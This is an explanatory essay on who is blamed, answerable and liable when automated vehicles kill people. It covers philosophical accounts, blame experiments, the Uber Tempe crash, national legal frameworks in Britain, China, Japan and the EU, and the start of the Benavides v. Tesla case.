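A defender could give up on blame and ask only for punishment, since criminal law does punish some people without proof of fault. But those offenses are mostly minor and carry little stigma, whereas a blank check might cover the killing of surrendering soldiers. Kiener adds that the punishment is fair only if the volunteer has a real choice. But if volunteers are free to refuse, there may be nobody to punish, and if signing is a condition of the job, they choose only once, before they know what the machines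 will do. This last point applies less to a regulator with a reliable forecast, because an official who accepted responsibility for the fleet would have a fair idea of what harm to expect.

Someone who consents to take the blame can still be a scapegoat. A company could pay a manager to accept responsibility in advance for any harm while other people made all the decisions. Danaher cites Madeleine Elish's warning about "moral crumple zones", in which people blame the user of an automated driving system, who usually had no say in its design, instead of those who own and control it. Champagne and Tonkens try to avoid this by requiring a volunteer of high standing, but even a high-ranking person may have had no say in when the cars brake.

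A blank check could also make behavior worse, because an organization that investigates itself may never hold the volunteer to the promise. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody.

If the organization does enforce the promise, officials may become too cautious. In the early 1980s, a team at the US Food and Drug Administration was ready to approve genetically engineered insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Their supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, worried about how a quick approval would look if anything went wrong. An official who signed a blank check for the invented fleet would be blamed for about three deaths a year. An official who refused to permit it would avoid blame, although human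 drivers would then kill five people a year. Blaming officials only when they are at fault gives them a better incentive, because a careful official can approve the fleet without fearing blame.

### Answering for a death without being at fault

Kiener instead proposes that people can volunteer to be answerable for harm, rather than to be blamed for it. Someone who helped to develop or use a machine can declare, before or after it causes harm, that they owe the injured an explanation. Like a promise, the declaration gives the injured a claim to that explanation. Owing an explanation is a much lighter burden than punishment, so an organization could fairly make it a condition of certain jobs.

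Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further, arguing that many such people are answerable without volunteering. On this view, a person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. Kiener's main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a truck driver who runs over a child despite having done everything right. It would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that this was bad luck and had nothing to do with the driver. The driver owes them an account of what happened, even if it is only that the driver took every care and could not prevent it.

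Kiener supports this with an argument from the legal philosopher John Gardner. Parents who have good reason to cancel a trip to the beach still have a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or apologizing to the children. Likewise, a driver who had a duty to guard against hitting people but hit someone anyway has to do the next best thing, which includes answering for it.

Many people involved with an autonomous system meet Kiener's two conditions. In one example, an engineer's software makes a car speed up when its sensors misread a brief gap in fog as clear conditions, and the owner has fitted fuel-saving tires that grip badly on wet roads. The car crashes, which neither the software nor the tires alone would have caused. Kiener holds that both people are answerable for the whole crash, not half of it each, because a person either is answerable or is not, although a larger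 contribution can make the duty to answer stronger. The same applies to testers, interface designers, safety consultants and regulators. Kiener therefore concludes that many people are responsible, whereas others see a responsibility gap.

When many people are responsible, a family cannot question them all, and singling out a few would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that volunteers can solve this by agreeing to be singled out. Another solution is to put each question to whoever made the relevant decision. The woman's family could ask the engineers why the software mistook a plastic sheet for a person, the operator why it kept the ready setting, and the regulator why it allowed a fleet with that rate of false alarms.

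Unlike the truck driver, the regulator could not tell the family that it had not expected to kill anyone, because it had expected about two people a year to die this way. It would have to explain why it considered the alternatives worse, using the evidence it had when it decided. If it had published a record of its decision before the crash, the family could check that it did not make up its reasons afterward.

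Some philosophers doubt that the truck driver is answerable at all. According to Kiener, David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the accident reflects no judgment of the driver's. But the regulator is answerable even on Shoemaker's stricter view, because its permission was a considered judgment about how many deaths to accept, and officials who would make the same decision again still endorse that judgment.

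Goetze reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If a child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner, people expect the parents to apologize and help clean up, even though the parents did not do it. Goetze calls the parents morally entangled with the child, because nobody can say exactly where their influence ends and the child's agency begins. Engineers are entangled with an autonomous system in much the same way, since they chose its training data and decided when its training was finished. In Goetze's main example, an armed drone kills a child. The engineers, military personnel and policy-makers involved should take responsibility, for instance by apologizing, offering compensation or explaining what happened, even if none of them is to blame.

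Moral entanglement suits engineers better than rule-setters. The regulator wrote down what it permitted and why, so its part in the woman's death is clear. Goetze also holds that entanglement is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity. A minister who cared little about the job might then owe the family less than a devoted one, which seems wrong. The decision itself is a better basis for the minister's duty.

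### Would it be better if nobody were responsible?

Danaher argues that society should welcome some responsibility gaps, because they spare people the burden of tragic choices. A choice is tragic when moral obligations conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it has to deny it to one of them, and may feel guilty whichever patient gets it.

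Danaher argues that people cope with tragic choices in three ways. They may persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, which means ignoring the truth. They may take responsibility and live with the result, but others are often too quick to blame and punish them. Or they may hand the choice to someone else, who then suffers instead, like the content moderators who look at disturbing posts so that others don't have to. A machine feels no distress, so handing the choice to one can cause less suffering. But this fails if people then trace responsibility back to whoever delegated the choice. Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable machines, and wants open deliberation before anyone delegates such a choice.

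One objection is that people are still responsible for deciding to delegate. Danaher discusses Ezio Di Nucci's version, in which hospital managers let a machine divide their budget and something goes wrong. Di Nucci thinks the managers are as responsible as if they had divided the money themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the resulting choice is troubling. For example, two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field do not decide where the boundary goes.

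Choosing the fleet's braking setting is a tragic choice in Danaher's sense, since either setting kills someone who would have lived under the other. But the operator made the choice and the regulator permitted it, rather than delegating it to a machine. Both knew how many pedestrians and people in following cars the setting would probably kill. They are in the position of the arbitrator, not the farmers, so Danaher's argument doesn't free them from responsibility for the result.

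They could try to gain that freedom by letting software choose the setting in a way nobody could inspect. Danaher suggests that an opaque system is sometimes preferable for tragic choices. But if a public rule were set this way, officials could not tell the family why the fleet accepted two deaths in following cars to spare two pedestrians. They could also use the software to hide a choice that was really theirs. Danaher concedes this danger and mentions Facebook, which pointed to the complexity of its algorithms when critics objected to antisemitic advertising categories.

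Danaher's argument works better for choices that no official made. If a car cannot avoid hitting one of two people, it may be a relief that no human had to choose, and there may be little point in looking for someone to blame. The argument also gives a good reason not to punish officials merely because people died under the option they chose, since people would have died under every other option too. In a review of the article for Jotwell, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2022) expected to keep arguing for closing accountability gaps, but with more nuance.

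### What each person owes the family

The table applies these distinctions to the woman's death, on the assumptions that everyone was careful and that the permission was justified.

| Person or body | Blame | Explanation owed | Regret | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | None | At most, what they saw | Understandable | None |
| Engineers | None | Why the software misread the plastic sheet, as far as they can tell | Fitting | Look for a fix |
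| Operator | None | Why it used the ready setting | Fitting for its staff | Install any reasonable fix and help to make good the loss |
| Regulator | None | Why it accepted about two such deaths a year | Fitting for its officials | Check the forecast and make sure that someone compensates the family |

The first column depends on the others. The family can't know that everyone was careful until the engineers, the operator and the regulator have explained themselves. Kiener makes the general point that answerability often begins as an inquiry and leads to blame only if the answers reveal a fault. An organization that refuses to explain on the grounds that it did nothing wrong is asking the family to take its word for it.

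Regret does not imply that the decision was a mistake. An official can be sorry that the woman died, recognize having had a part in her death, and still believe that the other setting would have killed more people. An apology needs more care, because it would be false if it admitted wrongdoing. In an honest apology, the regulator would say that it knowingly accepted a risk to people like her and that she died because of it.

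The duty to repair doesn't require blame either. The hiker who justifiably broke into a cabin still owed its owner for the furniture. Part of that duty is to protect people who are still alive. If the engineers learn from this crash how to tell a plastic sheet from a person, and the operator doesn't bother to install the update, somebody will be to blame for the next death of this kind.

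## Whom do people and the criminal law blame in practice?

In the hypothetical crash, the woman died although everyone had been careful. More often, both the machine and the person who should have been watching it make mistakes, and the public and prosecutors have to divide the blame. Experiments suggest that people then blame the human more than the machine. In the best-known criminal case, too, only the human was convicted.

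### Experiments on blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues asked Americans to judge hypothetical crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian (*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, 2018; journal version 2020). The car has a main driver and a backup driver who should correct the main driver's errors, and either can be a human or a machine. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. The two ratings barely differed, so the researchers combined them.

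In one version, the main driver does nothing wrong and the backup swerves into the pedestrian. The 786 participants in the first study then blamed the backup about equally whether it was a machine (84) or a human (87). In the other version, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the backup fails to step in, so both are at fault:

| Main driver | Backup driver | Blame for main driver | Blame for backup driver |
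|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

When a human and a machine shared the car, the human got 16 to 24 points more blame. The machine also got 10 to 15 points less blame with a human partner than with another machine, although it behaved the same way in both cases. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so a low opinion of the machine does not explain the gap.

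A second study, with 779 people, found gaps of 11 and 24 points and also included cars with only one driver. A fully automated car that failed to avoid the pedestrian scored 76, the same as a human in an ordinary car. The passenger in the automated car scored 33, though they had no part in the driving. In a third study, with 973 people, the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, and the gap between human and machine disappeared. The bias may therefore appear only when both drivers have clearly made a mistake.

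In other experiments, people blamed machines more than humans. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) described to participants crashes that another driver had caused. Participants held the maker of a blameless automated car more liable than a blameless human driver in the same position. The automated car caught their attention, and they imagined ways it could have avoided the crash.

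These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of crashes. People blame the machine less when a human could have stepped in, but when the car has no human driver, the company is the obvious one to blame. Makers of driver-assistance systems may therefore get less blame than they deserve, and robotaxi companies more.

Niek Beckers and colleagues (2022) found that participants mainly blamed the driver of a partly automated car for a crash, even when they recognized that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid it.

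Two studies from November 2026 look beyond ordinary drivers. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* surveys fire service personnel about crashes in ordinary and emergency driving. It infers from earlier research that blame may depend on who could have foreseen the harm as well as on who had physical control. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* has mock jurors divide fault for harm involving generative AI among the victim, the user and the company that deployed it. The jurors read one line about each party's conduct on points such as whether it caused the harm, and the researchers check that they understood it, so differences in how they divide the fault should reflect their judgment rather than confusion about the facts.

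Awad and colleagues conclude that juries could put too little pressure on makers of shared-control cars, so national safety rules may be necessary. But their participants only read a brief story online, while a real jury may hear days of evidence about a company's decisions. A prosecutor may also decide not to bring the case to a jury.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed her at about 39 miles an hour. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, was alone in the car.

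The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in a November 2019 report. The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 350 feet away and traveling at about 44 miles an hour. Hard braking would have stopped it in about 90 feet. But the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. At each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

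The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting because the company was worried about false alarms, so the car sounded a warning and began to slow gently only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the crash in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

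Uber thus chose to have few false alarms and relied on the backup driver to deal with the dangers its software missed.

Vasquez had been looking down for about a third of the trip, and looked up about a second before impact. Her phone was streaming a television show, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her.

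The NTSB also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. In late 2017 the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and its managers rarely checked the video of drivers at work. The NTSB traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

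In March 2019, eight months before that report, the prosecutor Sheila Polk announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her letter did not explain this conclusion in any detail. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

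### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argues that an operator with little control can absorb the blame and so protect a system and the organization behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

The Tempe case fits this description only in part. Vasquez could have taken over at any time, and an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, so she deserved some blame. But she was the only person to face criminal charges. People at Uber had chosen the one-second pause, disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and removed the second crew member. Each decision made Vasquez's attention more important, yet the company seldom checked it.

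Prosecutors may still have been right not to charge Uber. Criminal negligence requires much worse conduct than a civil claim does, and the company's decisions may have come from many people who each knew only part of the danger. But Polk decided not to charge Uber before the NTSB had published its findings about the company.

A human who deliberately defeats a safeguard is not a moral crumple zone. *读懂最高法新规* (安, 2026), a Chinese news explainer, describes a man who drank alcohol and then switched on his car's driver assistance in September 2025. He used an illegal device to bypass the driver-attention monitor and slept in the passenger seat while the car drove for 20 minutes. A court convicted him of dangerous driving, sentenced him to a month and a half in detention and fined him 4,000 yuan.

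Blame was less clear-cut after a bus crash in the Japanese village of Yahiko in April 2026. The operator of an automated bus switched to manual driving, and the bus mounted the sidewalk and injured two pedestrians. The Machine Record's *Yahiko Village autonomous bus Miko-pyon-go collided with two pedestrians in April 2026* (2026) reports that a committee looked beyond the operator. In its draft findings in November, the committee criticized the village's risk assessment, the training in taking over manually and the vague division of duties with a contractor. It also described an organization that put showing results ahead of safety and had already had two accidents. The village appointed the committee, which makes the criticism of the village more credible, but such a committee could as easily have protected its sponsor.

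### Great Britain's immunity for the person in the vehicle

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat (the "user-in-charge") commits no offense through the way an authorized vehicle drives while it is driving itself. They must stay fit to drive, since the vehicle may signal them to take over, and they lose this immunity if they don't do so within the time allowed. They remain responsible for matters other than driving, such as insurance and seat belts.

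A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must ensure that the vehicle keeps meeting the legal standard. If no one on board is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. When a vehicle breaks traffic law, the government can fine the company, require changes or suspend the authorization. Companies commit a crime if they withhold or misstate safety information, and the offense is more serious if the deception leads to a death or serious injury. In April 2026, the minister Lightwood was asked whether the criminal law dealt adequately with deaths and serious injuries, and pointed to this framework (*Driverless Vehicles*, 2026).

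The Act also provides for independent inspectors to investigate incidents. They have legal powers to obtain evidence, and their purpose is to find causes and reduce future risk, not to establish blame or liability. Police can investigate the same crash separately.

This arrangement suits a private car that drives itself on a motorway while its owner reads. The owner can use the car as designed without becoming a criminal when the software fails. But the immunity would not have protected Vasquez, because it applies only to authorized vehicles, and hers was a test car that she had to supervise. It doesn't apply to driver-assistance systems either. The experiments found the clearest bias against humans when control was shared, and British law still holds the human responsible in those cases.

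The immunity also cannot stop people from blaming passengers, as the score of 33 in the second study suggests. The scheme is not yet fully in operation because the safety principles are still in draft.

### China's draft law

The *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)* would make the manufacturer or importer deal with any traffic violation that an automated vehicle commits while driving itself. Under Article 97 of an unofficial translation, a company that believes the automated driving function had nothing to do with the violation would have to prove it. This burden is reasonable because the company holds most of the data. The draft would also require companies to cooperate with crash investigations and give the police relevant data.

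How much this would change companies' behavior depends on the penalties. The draft's general fine for drivers and owners is 50 to 200 yuan, or up to 500 in serious cases, which would be trivial for a carmaker. The police ministry would write the detailed procedure for automated vehicles later. A bigger threat to companies is another article, which requires authorities to suspend or prohibit driving systems that pose safety risks.

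The draft treats cars with only driver assistance as ordinary cars, so their drivers remain responsible. Its chapter on automated vehicles does not settle who commits a crime when an automated vehicle kills someone. The shift of responsibility toward manufacturers is therefore clear for traffic violations but not for homicide.

*China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the proposal went to the legislature's standing committee for a first reading in a session that began on August 25. It was not yet law when public comment closed on September 26, the deadline given in *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (MLex, 2026).

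The Supreme People's Court issued guidance on September 7 under which drivers can face criminal charges if they use an unauthorized device to evade an assistance system's monitoring and then cause a crash. Courts may also order manufacturers, sellers and operators to hand over complete driving records, which would help show when the system, rather than the driver, was at fault.

### Japan's review

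Japan's traffic law consists largely of duties on drivers and relies unusually heavily on criminal penalties, according to a presentation at the Digital Agency's *The 5th Meeting of the Sub-Working Group on Social Rules*. Courts can apply it when a human is supervising. After a fatal crash in Yokohama in 2018 involving a Tesla with driver assistance, a court convicted the driver of negligent driving, according to JSAE, Japan's society of automotive engineers. When there is no driver on board, it is much harder to say who had which duty.

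*AI時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方について* (2024), a summary of the government's review from Japan's Digital Agency (デジタル庁), reports that companies could not tell which precautions would be enough to avoid liability. A committee already investigated automated-vehicle crashes, but it had no legal powers and depended on voluntary cooperation. The agency wanted more specific safety standards and an independent investigator with legal powers. It also wanted authorities and courts to give proper weight to compliance with reasonable standards when judging administrative, criminal and civil liability.

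The proposal about compliance is controversial. IATSS's *Guidelines for the Disciplined Deployment of Level 4 Automated Driving Vehicles*, from a Japanese traffic safety association, points out that official guidelines have no democratic basis and do not bind judges, who must decide under criminal law whether someone committed a crime. Developers can therefore cite full compliance as evidence of care, but it does not guarantee that they will avoid prosecution. Full immunity would, but one paper submitted to the Digital Agency's *Third Meeting of the Sub-Working Group on Examining a Framework* argued that people would not accept it.

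Remote monitors could become the next moral crumple zone. At the Digital Agency's *Mobility Working Group (16th)* (2026), a member asked who would be at fault in a serious accident if one person was overseeing 10 or 20 vehicles. An official replied that the system and the vehicle are responsible in principle. Investigators would first check whether the vehicle was within its design limits and met safety standards, and the monitor would be responsible for serious negligence. That threshold makes sense because someone who divides their attention equally among 20 vehicles can watch each for only three minutes an hour, and should not be prosecuted for missing what happens in the other 57.

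Japan now plans to act on part of the review. IT之家's *消息称日本拟修订《道路交通法》* (2026), relaying a Nikkei Asia report of December 1, describes a bill for the parliamentary session that begins in January 2027. Companies that develop driving systems would share carmakers' current duty to recall vehicles and fix faults. The government also plans to let the Japan Transport Safety Board investigate accidents involving automated vehicles. This would give investigators the official standing that the 2024 review found they lacked, but it would not settle who is criminally liable.

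### Protecting honest reports and punishing concealment

Suppose an engineer on the invented fleet notices that a software update makes the cars brake for drifting plastic. If a report could become evidence against the engineer, staying silent is safer for the engineer but leaves people in following cars in danger. A body that has accepted a rate of harm depends on such reports to learn that the rate has changed.

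Aviation regulators have long waived some penalties in exchange for reports of mistakes. American pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs, and those who report an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

A crash needs a different rule, because the injured have a strong claim to see wrongdoing punished. The law could bar prosecutors from using statements to safety investigators against the people who made them, but still allow charges based on vehicle logs, company emails and other independent evidence. An engineer could then explain an honest error freely, but one who had ignored a lethal fault could not escape prosecution by confessing first. Prosecutors would lose some evidence, but without this protection many witnesses would probably say nothing.

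The protection should cover individuals, not companies. If reporting a fault gave a company immunity, it could report its faults without fixing them. Companies should have to report serious failures anyway, and be held responsible for what they do afterward.

At a South Korean seminar in August 2026, Kim Jong-gap of the country's road traffic authority argued that criminal responsibility should depend on whether each party did its duty, not on the outcome alone. *자율주행차 사고 나면 누구 책임* (설, 2026) lists some of those duties, such as manufacturers disclosing their systems' limits and fixing defects quickly, and safety managers inspecting vehicles. Under this approach, the careful engineers in the invented crash would face no charge even though a woman died. Managers who knew of a lethal fault and refused a cheap repair could be charged even if no one was hurt.

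Concealing or falsifying safety data should remain a crime even if the hidden failure was an honest mistake, because doing so prevents regulators from correcting the fault. Retaliating against employees who report a danger should remain a crime for the same reason.

Fines may not deter concealment, because companies can expect to get away with it some of the time. If a company's only concern is money, a fine deters it only when

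fine × probability of discovery > gain from concealment.

If investigators discovered one case of concealment in five, a $500,000 fine, like the one Cruise agreed to pay for its false report, would deter a company only when concealment was worth less than $100,000. A robotaxi company that risks losing its permits has far more at stake. Deterring it would take much larger fines, loss of the permits, or criminal charges against the managers who knowingly approved the false report.

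## Who pays under liability law, and does following the rules protect the maker?

Criminal fines normally go to the state, so a victim's family that needs money usually has to claim under liability law. In the hypothetical fleet example, a woman died after one of the cars braked for a plastic sheet. Her case is hard for liability law because nobody was careless, and whether her family receives anything depends largely on where she died.

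### Negligence

In a negligence claim, the family must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and a loss, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *Self-Driving Vehicles*. The careless person, or their employer or insurer, pays. If nobody was careless, the family bears the loss.

American judges sometimes test for carelessness with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

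B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Courts seldom put numbers into the formula. For the fleet's sensors, it gives the same results as the ordinary cost-benefit test: leaving out the $400 sensor is careless, but leaving out the $1,000 one is not.

Even if the operator was careless to leave out the $400 sensor, the family would have to show that the sensor would probably have prevented this crash. It would prevent one of the six deaths that occur every two years. Without other evidence, the chance that hers was the preventable death is one in six, and courts generally require more than one in two. The family would need to use the car's logs to show that the sensor would have recognized the plastic sheet.

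Greenberg Traurig notes that scholars are debating a "reasonable computer driver" standard, which would compare the software with a reasonable human driver. The family could then base its case on whether a careful person would have braked hard for drifting plastic, which is much easier to argue than whether the engineers were careless.

### American design-defect law

The family could instead claim that the car's design was defective, since nothing had gone wrong in manufacturing. Many American courts use a risk-utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. In Florida, plaintiffs must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. This description comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports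 Tesla in a case discussed below.

Braking less readily might have saved the woman, but four people a year would die instead of three, so the maker could deny that it is a reasonable alternative. The $400 sensor is a better candidate, as is software that slows the car less abruptly. Either way, the family would have to pay an engineer to explain the alternative. Lawyers call this strict liability, but the test is much like the one for negligence, except that it applies to the car instead of the people who designed it.

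Florida courts also use a consumer-expectations test, which is based on whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. This test is better for the family, since few people expect a car to stop for plastic. But the courts judge a design by the knowledge available when the maker built it, so a better sensor invented later would not help the family's case.

The manufacturer usually pays, though Greenberg Traurig says the software provider or a remote operator may also be at fault. Some states require large insurance policies, including more than $5 million for driverless testing in California, Nevada and Arizona. Under design-defect law, the maker generally isn't liable for harm that no reasonable alternative design could have prevented, and the woman's death probably falls in that category.

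### The EU's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that companies place on the market from December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. Each member country must write it into national law. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Cars already on the market stay under the old rules, but a software update that substantially modifies a car could bring it under the new ones.

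The family would have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered a loss, and that the defect caused the loss. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Unlike the American risk-utility test, this definition does not require the family to propose a better design.

The maker could answer that nobody is entitled to expect a car with no false alarms, and that this one kills fewer people than human drivers do. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) write in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* that product liability can be hard to apply when a product causes damage while working as intended, such as a drone that lands automatically to avoid a passenger aircraft.

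Several rebuttable presumptions help the family. A court must presume a defect if the maker withholds evidence it has a duty to disclose, if the car did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the crash. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect was likely. The preamble in the Council of the European Union's text gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. It also says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for harm caused by that behavior.

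The manufacturer pays, or the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. A court may reduce the amount if the injured person was at fault, but not because a third party also contributed. Neither a contract nor a national cap can limit the claim. The directive excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used only for business. It generally bars claims brought more than ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

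The directive does not cover an operator that did not make the car, but other national laws still apply. German traffic law, for example, makes a vehicle's keeper liable, without proof of fault, for most injuries the vehicle causes.

### Britain's insurer-first rule

Under the UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* (2018), an automated vehicle's insurer is liable if the vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The family must prove only that the vehicle at least partly caused the accident and that they suffered a loss, not that the vehicle was defective. The insurer cannot avoid paying by showing that the engineers were careful or that a regulator approved the braking setting.

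Ordinary motor insurance covers harm caused by the driver's fault, as Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead* points out, so it does not fit a car driven by software. Clyde & Co's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 completes journey and receives Royal Assent* (2018) describes a new "single insurer" approach, in which injured people, including the person in the driver's seat, claim from the automated vehicle's insurer.

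The payment falls if the injured person was partly to blame. If a court found that the woman had followed too closely and was 25% responsible, her family would receive 75% of the full amount. The Act also excludes damage to the automated vehicle itself. A person in charge of the vehicle gets nothing if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting it drive itself at the wrong time. An insurer may exclude cover for an insured person who tampered with the software or skipped a safety-critical update. It must still pay a stranger such as the woman, but can then recover money from the insured person responsible.

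After settling with the family, the insurer can claim from anyone else who would have been liable to them, such as the manufacturer. To do so, it must prove carelessness or a defect. This is still difficult, but the dispute is now between companies that can afford engineers, and it happens after the family has been able to claim. If the insurer loses, it can spread the cost through premiums. If each death cost £2 million, for example, the fleet's three deaths a year would add £600 to the annual cost of insuring each of its 10,000 cars.

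As passed, the Act applies only to vehicles that a minister has listed as able to drive themselves safely. Its insurer-first rule also doesn't cover people injured by a private owner's uninsured car.

The table shows how the family's position changes with the cause of the crash, assuming that the woman was not at fault.

| Cause of the false alarm | Negligence | US design defect | EU directive | Britain |
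|---|---|---|---|---|
| No available design would have avoided it | Nothing | Probably nothing | Uncertain | Insurer pays |
| The maker left out a $400 sensor that would have prevented it | Maker pays | Maker pays | Maker probably pays | Insurer pays, then can claim from the maker |
| The operator's mechanic ignored a broken sensor | Operator pays | Nothing from the maker | Nothing from the maker if the sensor broke after sale | Insurer pays |
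| A defect that nobody could have discovered | Nothing | Probably nothing | Depends on the country | Insurer pays |

### What official approval changes

A compliance defense is the argument that a maker is not liable, or is less liable, because it followed the official rules. In most American states, compliance is evidence for the jury to weigh and does not settle the case. Florida goes further. Under its "Government rules defense", a court presumes a product is not defective if it met a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, though the plaintiff can rebut the presumption. This defense currently gives an automated fleet little protection, because no federal standard specifies how automated cars must drive.

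Under the EU directive, compliance excuses a maker only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. Suppose a rule required every car to brake whenever the probability of a collision reached 9%. The maker could cite the rule as a defense against claims over the resulting false alarms. If the regulator only permitted that threshold, the maker chose it and can still be held liable. Regulators who accept harm in advance usually permit a setting rather than require it, as when they approve the fleet's ready setting.

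#### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, a conflicting state-law claim. Under the federal vehicle safety statute, meeting a standard does not exempt a maker from liability at common law, but the Supreme Court has still found some claims pre-empted. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. Federal regulators had let makers choose among several restraint systems because they wanted a mix of systems, introduced gradually. The Court ruled that her claim was pre-empted because it would have interfered with that policy.

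In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court let a similar claim proceed. Regulators had allowed either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in some rear seats, but preserving that choice was not an important aim of the rule. A maker's freedom to choose blocks a claim only if preserving it was such an aim. NHTSA's emergency-braking rule lets makers choose a margin above a minimum, so a maker might cite *Geier*, but the rule looks more like the one in *Williamson*. According to Greenberg Traurig, the SELF DRIVE Act, as introduced in February 2026, would not protect compliant makers from common-law claims.

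#### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The EU directive excuses a maker if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the maker itself knew. A company that controls its cars through software updates must keep up with that knowledge after selling them. Countries may depart from this defense. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products.

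The defense would fail in the woman's case because the regulator had forecast two such deaths a year. It would probably also fail in many cases where nobody foresaw the failure. Few people had thought of a robotaxi dragging a trapped pedestrian, but a simple test would have revealed the problem, and a maker cannot use the defense just because it never ran the test.

#### Suing the regulator

The family would find it very hard to win damages from the regulator for its decision. Americans can sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, but not over choices that involve policy judgment. The Supreme Court applied this exception in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), after a fire on an airliner the government had certified. The aviation agency had decided to spot-check manufacturers' work because it could not inspect everything, and the Court refused to second-guess that decision.

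Four years later, in *Berkovitz v. United States*, the Court allowed a claim over a baby who caught polio from a vaccine. The family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the rules required. Officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule. The dead woman's family might therefore have a claim if the regulator had skipped a required test, but not over its choice to accept three deaths instead of four.

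English courts are also reluctant to make a public body pay for failing to prevent harm that someone else caused. These limits let officials make difficult choices without fearing a lawsuit after every death. But if following the rules fully protected the maker too, a victim's family could get no compensation from either of the organizations that chose the risk.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Florida case tested several of these rules, although it concerned driver assistance, not an automated vehicle. The facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a rural road in Key Largo using Autopilot, which could steer and control speed but required him to watch the road. He pressed the accelerator to go 62 miles an hour, overriding Autopilot's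 limit of 45 on that road, and then reached down for a dropped phone.

The Tesla ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured. The car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled its braking.

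Tesla's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often restored Autopilot by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again.

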